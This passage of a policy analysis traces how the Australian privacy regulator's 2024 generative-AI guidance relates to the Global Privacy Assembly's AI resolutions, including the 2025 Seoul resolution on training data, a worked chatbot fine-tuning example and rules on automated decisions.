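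After discussions with the industry, sixteen authorities, again including the OAIC, issued a concluding statement on 28 October 2024. AI training had become a larger concern by then, and the signatories stressed that platforms must comply with privacy law when they use personal information, including information from their own services, to develop large language models. They also advised platforms that allow some scraping by contract to check that the other party keeps to the terms, because a contract alone does not make scraping lawful.

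### The OAIC's guides of October 2024

A week before the concluding statement, the OAIC published guides on AI for two audiences. Kind announced them in the OAIC's *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business*, describing AI governance as one of industry's main concerns. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC’s Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*, the OAIC's first advice on the subject had appeared a month earlier in a working paper by the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, through which the OAIC works with other Australian regulators.

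The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* is for organisations that build models, fine-tune them or supply data for them. It covers planning a model and compiling its training data under APPs 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10, but not testing or deployment.

The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* advises organisations that buy or use AI tools to check how a product was trained and tested, and who can see what they enter into it. It treats information that an AI system generates or infers about a person as a new collection, which must comply with APP 3. As best practice, it recommends that staff not enter personal information into public chatbots.

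One of its examples shows why the output matters too. A training company asked a chatbot for fictional case studies for a course at an Australian prison. One of the case studies described the real case of a former employee, including full names and details from ongoing court proceedings.

### The developer guide and the 2023 resolution

The OAIC's guide for developers is consistent with the GPA's resolution on public data but is more detailed. The OAIC warns developers not to assume that they may use information just because it is public. It considers scraping generally covert. Whether scraping is also unfair depends on factors such as the sensitivity of the information, what the person would expect and whether they made it public themselves. Many photographs contain sensitive information, which developers must delete if they have neither consent nor an applicable exception. They cannot infer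 consent from a website's failure to block scrapers. On whether scraping is lawful and fair, the OAIC cites two of its own cases, the Clearview determination and a 2024 decision about the business Court Data Australia.

The two texts also agree that organisations should not reuse data in ways people would not reasonably expect. But this is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other, because the same test has been part of APP 6 since the principles took effect in 2014. The OAIC applies the test to a social media company that wants, in 2024, to use posts collected since 2010 to train a language model that it will license to others. Changing the privacy policy would not be enough, since users could not have expected this use when they wrote the posts. But a chatbot provider could probably train later versions on users' prompts if a notice above the input box had clearly told them it would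 do this.

Australian law can be stricter than European law on the reuse of personal information. Stephanie Otorepec, an OAIC director, points out in *Can personal information be used to develop or train a generative AI* that the Privacy Act has no exception for legitimate interests or business improvement. The OAIC is inconsistent about whether developers may offer an opt-out instead of seeking consent. In some passages it advises developers to seek consent "and/or" offer an opt-out, while in others it recommends both.

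The difference is clearer on accuracy. The GPA members wanted all developers to filter false or misleading information out of their training data. The OAIC asks for reasonable steps under APP 10, which depend on what the model is for. A model that writes songs needs fewer safeguards than one that summarises insurance claims for assessors. Outputs may not have to be entirely accurate if the developer intends them as guesses rather than facts about a person and makes this clear. The OAIC's standard is more workable for a language model, which can produce false statements even when its training data is sound. But it leaves more to the developer's judgement, and users may ignore a disclaimer.

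The OAIC is also less demanding on impact assessments. Under the resolution, developers must carry out an assessment before training on personal data and should do another when they make a major change to a system's functions. The OAIC recommends an assessment early in the project and regular updates, but acknowledges that the developer of a general-purpose model may not yet know how people will use it. The OAIC could not simply have adopted the GPA's rule, because Australian law requires government agencies to assess high-risk projects but places no general duty on private companies to do so.

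The guide offers least on individual rights. The GPA members devoted a whole principle to them, including access, correction and erasure where the law provides for them. The OAIC leaves access and correction outside the guide's scope, and only suggests that developers design their models and record their data sources with those rights in mind. This is partly because Australia has no general right to erasure, but access and correction are existing rights under APPs 12 and 13. There is also a technical problem, because "unlearning", or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, did not yet seem reliable, as Otorepec notes. Someone whose information is already in a model would therefore learn little from the guide about what the developer has to do for them.

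### Where the guides' advice came from

The OAIC cites no GPA text in the developer guide and does not mention the GPA in the main text of the guide on commercial products. It cites other sources for some of the advice that most resembles the GPA's. Both the resolution and the developer guide suggest filtering a model's output, but the OAIC cites a paper that Australia's online safety regulator published in August 2023, two months before the resolution. In the guide on commercial products, the OAIC warns that recruitment software may be biased and cites an article in *The Guardian*, although the GPA adopted its employment resolution in the same month the article appeared. The OAIC also calls for human oversight and meaningful explanations in that guide, much as the GPA did in its 2020 accountability resolution. To explain the forms of oversight, it cites an Australian document by a research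 centre and Victoria's information commissioner.

Otorepec names three foreign sources that the OAIC considered: the British regulator's consultations on generative AI, the French regulator's AI "how-to sheets" and a set of principles by Canada's privacy regulators. The OAIC tried to align its advice with international guidance where possible, including on accuracy. The British regulator had also proposed that how accurate a model must be should depend on its purpose, so the guide's advice on accuracy probably draws more on the British regulator's work than on the GPA's.

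The resolution might still have influenced Australia indirectly through the British, French and Canadian federal authorities, which co-sponsored it, and the Canadian principles came out two months after it. But those authorities also belonged to the group that drafted the resolution, so they may have given the same advice there and in their own publications.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024) shows that overlap between a regulator's guidance and the resolution is not proof of influence. The working group asked its members how they were implementing the resolution. New Zealand's guidance covered every principle except the rights of data subjects, but it dated from September 2023, a month before the resolution. Kenya's regulator offers better evidence of influence, because it advises organisations to follow international standards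 and names the resolution as one of them. The OAIC was not among the sixteen authorities that replied. The report also lists no Australian guidance, but that may only be because the working group finished compiling the report before the OAIC published its guides.

The resolution therefore probably had little direct effect on the guides, and the OAIC would very likely have given much the same advice without it. The OAIC organised the developer guide around the APPs rather than the GPA's nine principles, and left out subjects the APPs do not cover, such as AI models' energy use.

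## The 2025 resolution on training AI models, submitted by the OAIC

The OAIC made its largest single contribution to the GPA's work on AI in Seoul in September 2025, as the sole sponsor of a resolution on using personal data to train AI models. The members adopted it on 19 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly adopted Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) reports that the members adopted only three resolutions in Seoul, two of them about AI, after seven in 2023 and five in 2024.

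Fifteen authorities co-sponsored the resolution, including those of Canada, New Zealand, Hong Kong, the Philippines, France, Italy and Ireland. The Irish authority leads European privacy supervision of several large American technology companies. The British regulator, the OAIC's partner on both facial recognition resolutions, did not co-sponsor this one.

The United States Federal Trade Commission abstained, and the Global Privacy Assembly recorded no reason. The commission also abstained on the session's other AI resolution, so it was probably not objecting to anything specific to the OAIC's draft. Its abstention still matters because many of the largest AI developers are American and the commission is the federal agency that oversees their privacy practices.

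### Three stages of training, and distillation

The resolution covers pre-training, training and fine-tuning but defines none of them. In pre-training, a developer runs a very large, general dataset, often taken mostly from the web, through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. Fine-tuning, as the OAIC defines it in its 2024 guide for developers, means modifying a trained model with a smaller, targeted dataset to suit a more specialised use. The resolution therefore covers a business that adapts someone else's model, even if it has never built one. "Training" can refer to the whole process, but the members may have listed it separately to cover simpler models, such as a fraud detector that a bank builds from a single dataset without pre-training.

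The members were also worried that developers had begun "distilling data", some of it personal, from existing models without a legal basis. Distillation normally means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar abilities from a smaller and cheaper model. The resolution's phrase is broader and could also cover prompting a model to repeat personal details from its training data. In either case, a second developer could obtain information about people without seeing the original dataset, and those people would be unlikely to find out. None of the resolution's principles mentions distillation by name. The closest, on security, requires developers to guard against attempts to extract personal data from a trained model.

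### The principles and commitments

The members set out eight principles:

1. Lawful and fair basis: developers must collect data fairly, lawfully and transparently, even when it is public, and should check it for unwanted bias.
2. Purpose: a new use of data must be compatible with the original purpose, or have the person's consent or legal authority.
3. Minimisation: developers should consider whether they can train the model with less personal data or none.
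4. Transparency: they must tell people what kinds of data they use, where it came from, how long they will keep it and who else will receive it.
5. Accuracy: they must take reasonable steps to make the model accurate.
6. Security: they must protect the data at every stage of development.
7. Accountability and privacy by design: they should build in protections from the outset and be able to demonstrate what they did.
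8. Individual rights: they must enable people to find out how they use their data, where the law provides for this, and should allow requests for deletion and objections.

The Future of Privacy Forum calls these principles familiar and compares them to the OECD's. They also overlap heavily with the 2023 resolution on generative AI, which already dealt with public data and with attacks that extract training data, though the concern about distillation is new. The 2025 resolution focuses more narrowly on how developers make a model, but its principles apply to all kinds of AI models, not just generative ones.

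The 2025 resolution is milder than the members' 2023 position on two points. In 2023 the members wanted developers to filter false information out of their training data and to carry out an impact assessment before training on personal data. In 2025 they asked for "reasonable steps" on accuracy and mentioned impact assessments only as an example of what developers of high-risk projects should do. Both changes brought the GPA closer to the position the OAIC had taken in its 2024 guide. However, the change on assessments may not be due to Australian influence, since European law also requires them only where the risk is high.

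The members then made four commitments. They agreed that existing privacy law applies to training, and promised to promote the principles to developers, policymakers and bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations. They also promised to coordinate enforcement so that a consistent standard applies, and to share what they learn. They set no deadlines and did not ask anyone to report back. As sponsor, the OAIC only had to provide a contact for other members for a year, until September 2026.

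The agreement that existing law applies is probably the most useful of the four to a regulator. If a developer argues that training is a new activity that privacy law was not written to cover, or that regulators should wait for AI legislation, an authority in a small country can now reply that its counterparts around the world have rejected that view. PrivCom, Bermuda's regulator and a co-sponsor, emphasised the same point when it announced the resolution.

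### The accuracy principle and the OAIC's guide

The resolution's principle on accuracy is the clearest evidence that Australian guidance shaped a GPA text. It repeats, almost word for word, the first of the "top five takeaways" in the guide for developers, which the OAIC published on 21 October 2024, eleven months before the Seoul session.

| | OAIC guide, 2024 | Global Privacy Assembly resolution, 2025 |
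|---|---|---|
| Level of care | "commensurate with the likely increased level of risk in an AI context" | "commensurate with the likely increased level of risk in an AI context" |
| Data | "using high quality datasets" | "using high quality datasets" |
| Testing | "undertaking appropriate testing" | "undertaking appropriate testing to ensure a high degree of accuracy" |
| Disclaimers | "additional safeguards for certain high privacy risk uses" | "additional safeguards for certain high privacy risk uses" |

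The two documents make the points in the same order, and the full sentence on disclaimers is identical. Regulators working separately would not have produced this by chance. In a smaller match, the guide says AI could benefit the Australian economy and society "by improving efficiency and productivity", and the resolution uses the same words about AI's benefits to society in general.

The OAIC wrote the guide and submitted the resolution, so the match between them mainly shows what the OAIC put into the draft. It does not show that the French or Canadian regulator changed its mind about accuracy. Still, the co-sponsors backed the Australian wording, and the Federal Trade Commission was the only member that held back from adopting it.

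The one substantive addition, on testing, makes the principle stricter. In the guide, how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. The members wanted highly accurate outputs without distinguishing between purposes, although the reference to the level of risk allows for some distinction. It is unclear who proposed the addition.

Other parts of the resolution read as if Europeans had drafted them, or the OAIC had written them with Europeans in mind. The phrase "legitimate, specific and explicit purpose" in the minimisation principle rearranges wording from Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation, and the call for intelligible and easily accessible information closely follows Article 12. The resolution also uses "collection, use and disclosure" throughout, which is the Privacy Act's term for handling personal information. Canadian law uses the same term, so it is only weak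 evidence of Australian drafting.

By Otorepec's account, the OAIC had tried to follow overseas guidance on accuracy, among other subjects. Two of the regulators it had consulted, the French and the Canadian, then co-sponsored its resolution. On accuracy, at least, the OAIC seems to have adopted ideas from abroad, put them in its own words in the guide, and then used that wording in the resolution.

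### Where the text goes beyond Australian law

The OAIC sponsored a resolution that includes rights beyond those in Australian law. The principle on individual rights begins with "Where provided by law", which limits the duty to let people find out how a developer has used their data. The next sentence, on deleting data and objecting to its use, has no such limit but uses only "should". The resolution then repeats "where provided by law" in requiring developers to put measures in place so that people can exercise these rights.

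Australia has no general right to deletion or to object, so a developer there can comply with every binding rule and still refuse both requests. Read as a whole, the principle does not require the developer to agree to them, though agreeing would be good practice. The qualification allowed a regulator without an erasure law to propose the text and regulators with one to support it. It also means that the resolution gives Australians no new remedy. They could gain one if Parliament enacts the right to erasure in the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026, the draft that Ford describes.

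The resolution also covers more organisations than the Privacy Act does. The members addressed "all entities" that use personal data to train models, but the Act exempts most small businesses. In many cases, a small start-up can therefore train a model without having any obligations under the Act to the people whose data it uses.

### Fine-tuning a chatbot on old customer messages

Suppose a large Australian internet provider has kept its customer support chats from 2018 to 2022 and wants to fine-tune a chatbot on them. Most of the chats include a name and address. In some, customers ask for more time to pay because they have been ill.

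Under the resolution's purpose principle, the provider has to compare the new use with its original reason for collecting the messages, which was to solve customers' problems. A chatbot for the same support desk is arguably compatible with that purpose, but a model that the provider licenses to other companies is much less so. The use should also match what customers would reasonably expect, and someone who complained about a slow connection in 2018 had little reason to expect the complaint to help train a chatbot.

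The minimisation principle is more useful here. The provider does not need customers' identities to train the chatbot to talk someone through resetting a router. It could replace names and addresses with placeholders, leave out every chat that mentions health, or train only on its employees' replies. If a chatbot trained that way works about as well, the provider would find it hard to justify using more data. Under the transparency principle, it would also have to tell customers in good time which messages it will use, how long it will keep them and whether an outside supplier will receive them.

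Under the APPs, the main question is whether APP 6 allows the new use without consent. Support chats and a support chatbot are plainly related, but it is harder to show that customers would reasonably expect the new use. The OAIC looks particularly at what people expected when the organisation collected their information, and considers that in many cases a developer will struggle to show they expected AI training. In a checklist, the OAIC directs developers to what they told people in their collection notices and in any notices since. A notice from 2018 that mentioned only "improving our services" would probably not help much.

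The provider could instead ask for consent. Under the OAIC's one-page summary of the guide, it could also offer customers a meaningful and informed chance to opt out, though this would work poorly for former customers whose email addresses are no longer active. The chats about illness contain sensitive information, so the new use would have to be directly related to the old one, and training a chatbot has little to do with giving a sick customer more time to pay. The provider should leave those chats out or get consent.

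The provider could avoid most of these problems by de-identifying the chats, since the APPs do not cover information that no longer relates to an identifiable person. But removing the names may not be enough, because people put all sorts of details into free text. The OAIC advises assuming that the Act applies if there is any doubt. Under APP 11, the provider may already have been obliged to destroy or de-identify the chats of customers who left years ago, if it no longer needed them.

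The resolution and the APPs thus lead to much the same practical advice, but they would differ if every customer consented. APP 6 would then let the provider use the chats with the names left in, because the reasonable necessity test in APP 3 applies when an organisation collects information, not when it later reuses it. Under the resolution, the provider would still have to consider whether it could do without the names.

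### Human oversight and the new rules on automated decisions

The resolution has had little visible effect in Australia so far. The OAIC does not appear to have revised its developer guide since October 2024, and it is unclear whether it has relied on the resolution in any enforcement action over AI training. Apart from facial recognition, the OAIC's main new work on AI in 2026 concerned automated decisions, which were the subject of the other AI resolution from Seoul.

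That resolution, which Canada submitted for the AI working group, is about what makes human oversight of an AI system's decisions meaningful. The members were worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. An overseer should therefore have the authority to disagree without fear of reprisal, a clear role, enough expertise and time, and a chance to step in before a decision does harm. Employers should judge overseers on how diligently they check decisions rather than on outcomes. The Global Privacy Assembly also suggested "secret shopping", in which an organisation deliberately inserts wrong decisions to see whether its staff catch them. If a system makes too many decisions to check individually, the organisation could check samples. The members warned that none of these measures would make up for a badly designed system.

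The OAIC is not among the resolution's thirteen listed co-sponsors. The list may be incomplete, because it also omits PrivCom, which reports that it co-sponsored both AI resolutions. The OAIC could have commented on the draft as a member of the working group.

Australia's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 10 December 2026, require much less because they cover only what an organisation discloses in its privacy policy. Ten weeks before that date, the OAIC published guidance for organisations in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). If the internet provider's chatbot decided which customers could have more time to pay, the provider would probably have to disclose this, but it would not have to let an employee review the chatbot's refusals. Min describes stricter rules in California, where businesses will have to notify people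 beforehand, offer them an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and explain the outcome.

The Australian rules match the resolution only on transparency, and neither Seoul text can have prompted them, because Parliament passed them in late 2024.

### Joint statements

The OAIC also works with smaller groups of regulators outside the GPA's formal resolutions. In February 2025, seven months before the Seoul assembly, it joined the French, Irish, South Korean and British regulators in a statement on data governance for AI. The five committed to, among other things, developing a shared understanding of the legal grounds for using personal data in training, the central problem of the OAIC's later resolution. The French and Irish regulators co-sponsored that resolution.

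A much larger group issued a statement on 23 February 2026. According to the EDPS's *International Conferences*, 61 authorities were responding to AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge or consent, and they were especially worried about harm to children. It is unclear whether the OAIC signed, but it would have had no legal difficulty doing so, since it had advised developers in 2024 that a deepfake of an identifiable person is personal information under the Privacy Act.

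### The Brussels session of November 2026

The Global Privacy Assembly next met in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, alongside a European congress for privacy professionals. Members adopted resolutions on AI in education and on agentic AI, and others on subjects such as privacy-enhancing technologies and data protection in the fight against money laundering. It is unclear whether the OAIC sponsored or co-sponsored either of the AI resolutions.

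The education resolution falls within the remit of the GPA's Digital Education Working Group, chaired by the French regulator, CNIL, so the OAIC is unlikely to have led on it. The first of the resolution's eleven principles makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration. Others cover automated decisions about pupils and the contracts under which schools buy software. According to CNIL, the members also committed to emphasising the need for a legal framework for AI in schools. This goes further than their promises in Seoul to apply existing law.

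The resolution on agentic AI came five months after the APPA forum in Hong Kong discussed the same subject. Min argues that privacy law, more than AI legislation, will govern such agents, and cites Australia's rules on automated decisions as an example. Those rules would apply to an agent that rejects a rental application or cuts off a customer's service, but usually not to one that books a restaurant, even if it reads all its user's email to do so. The other APPs would still limit what a company running that agent could do with the email.
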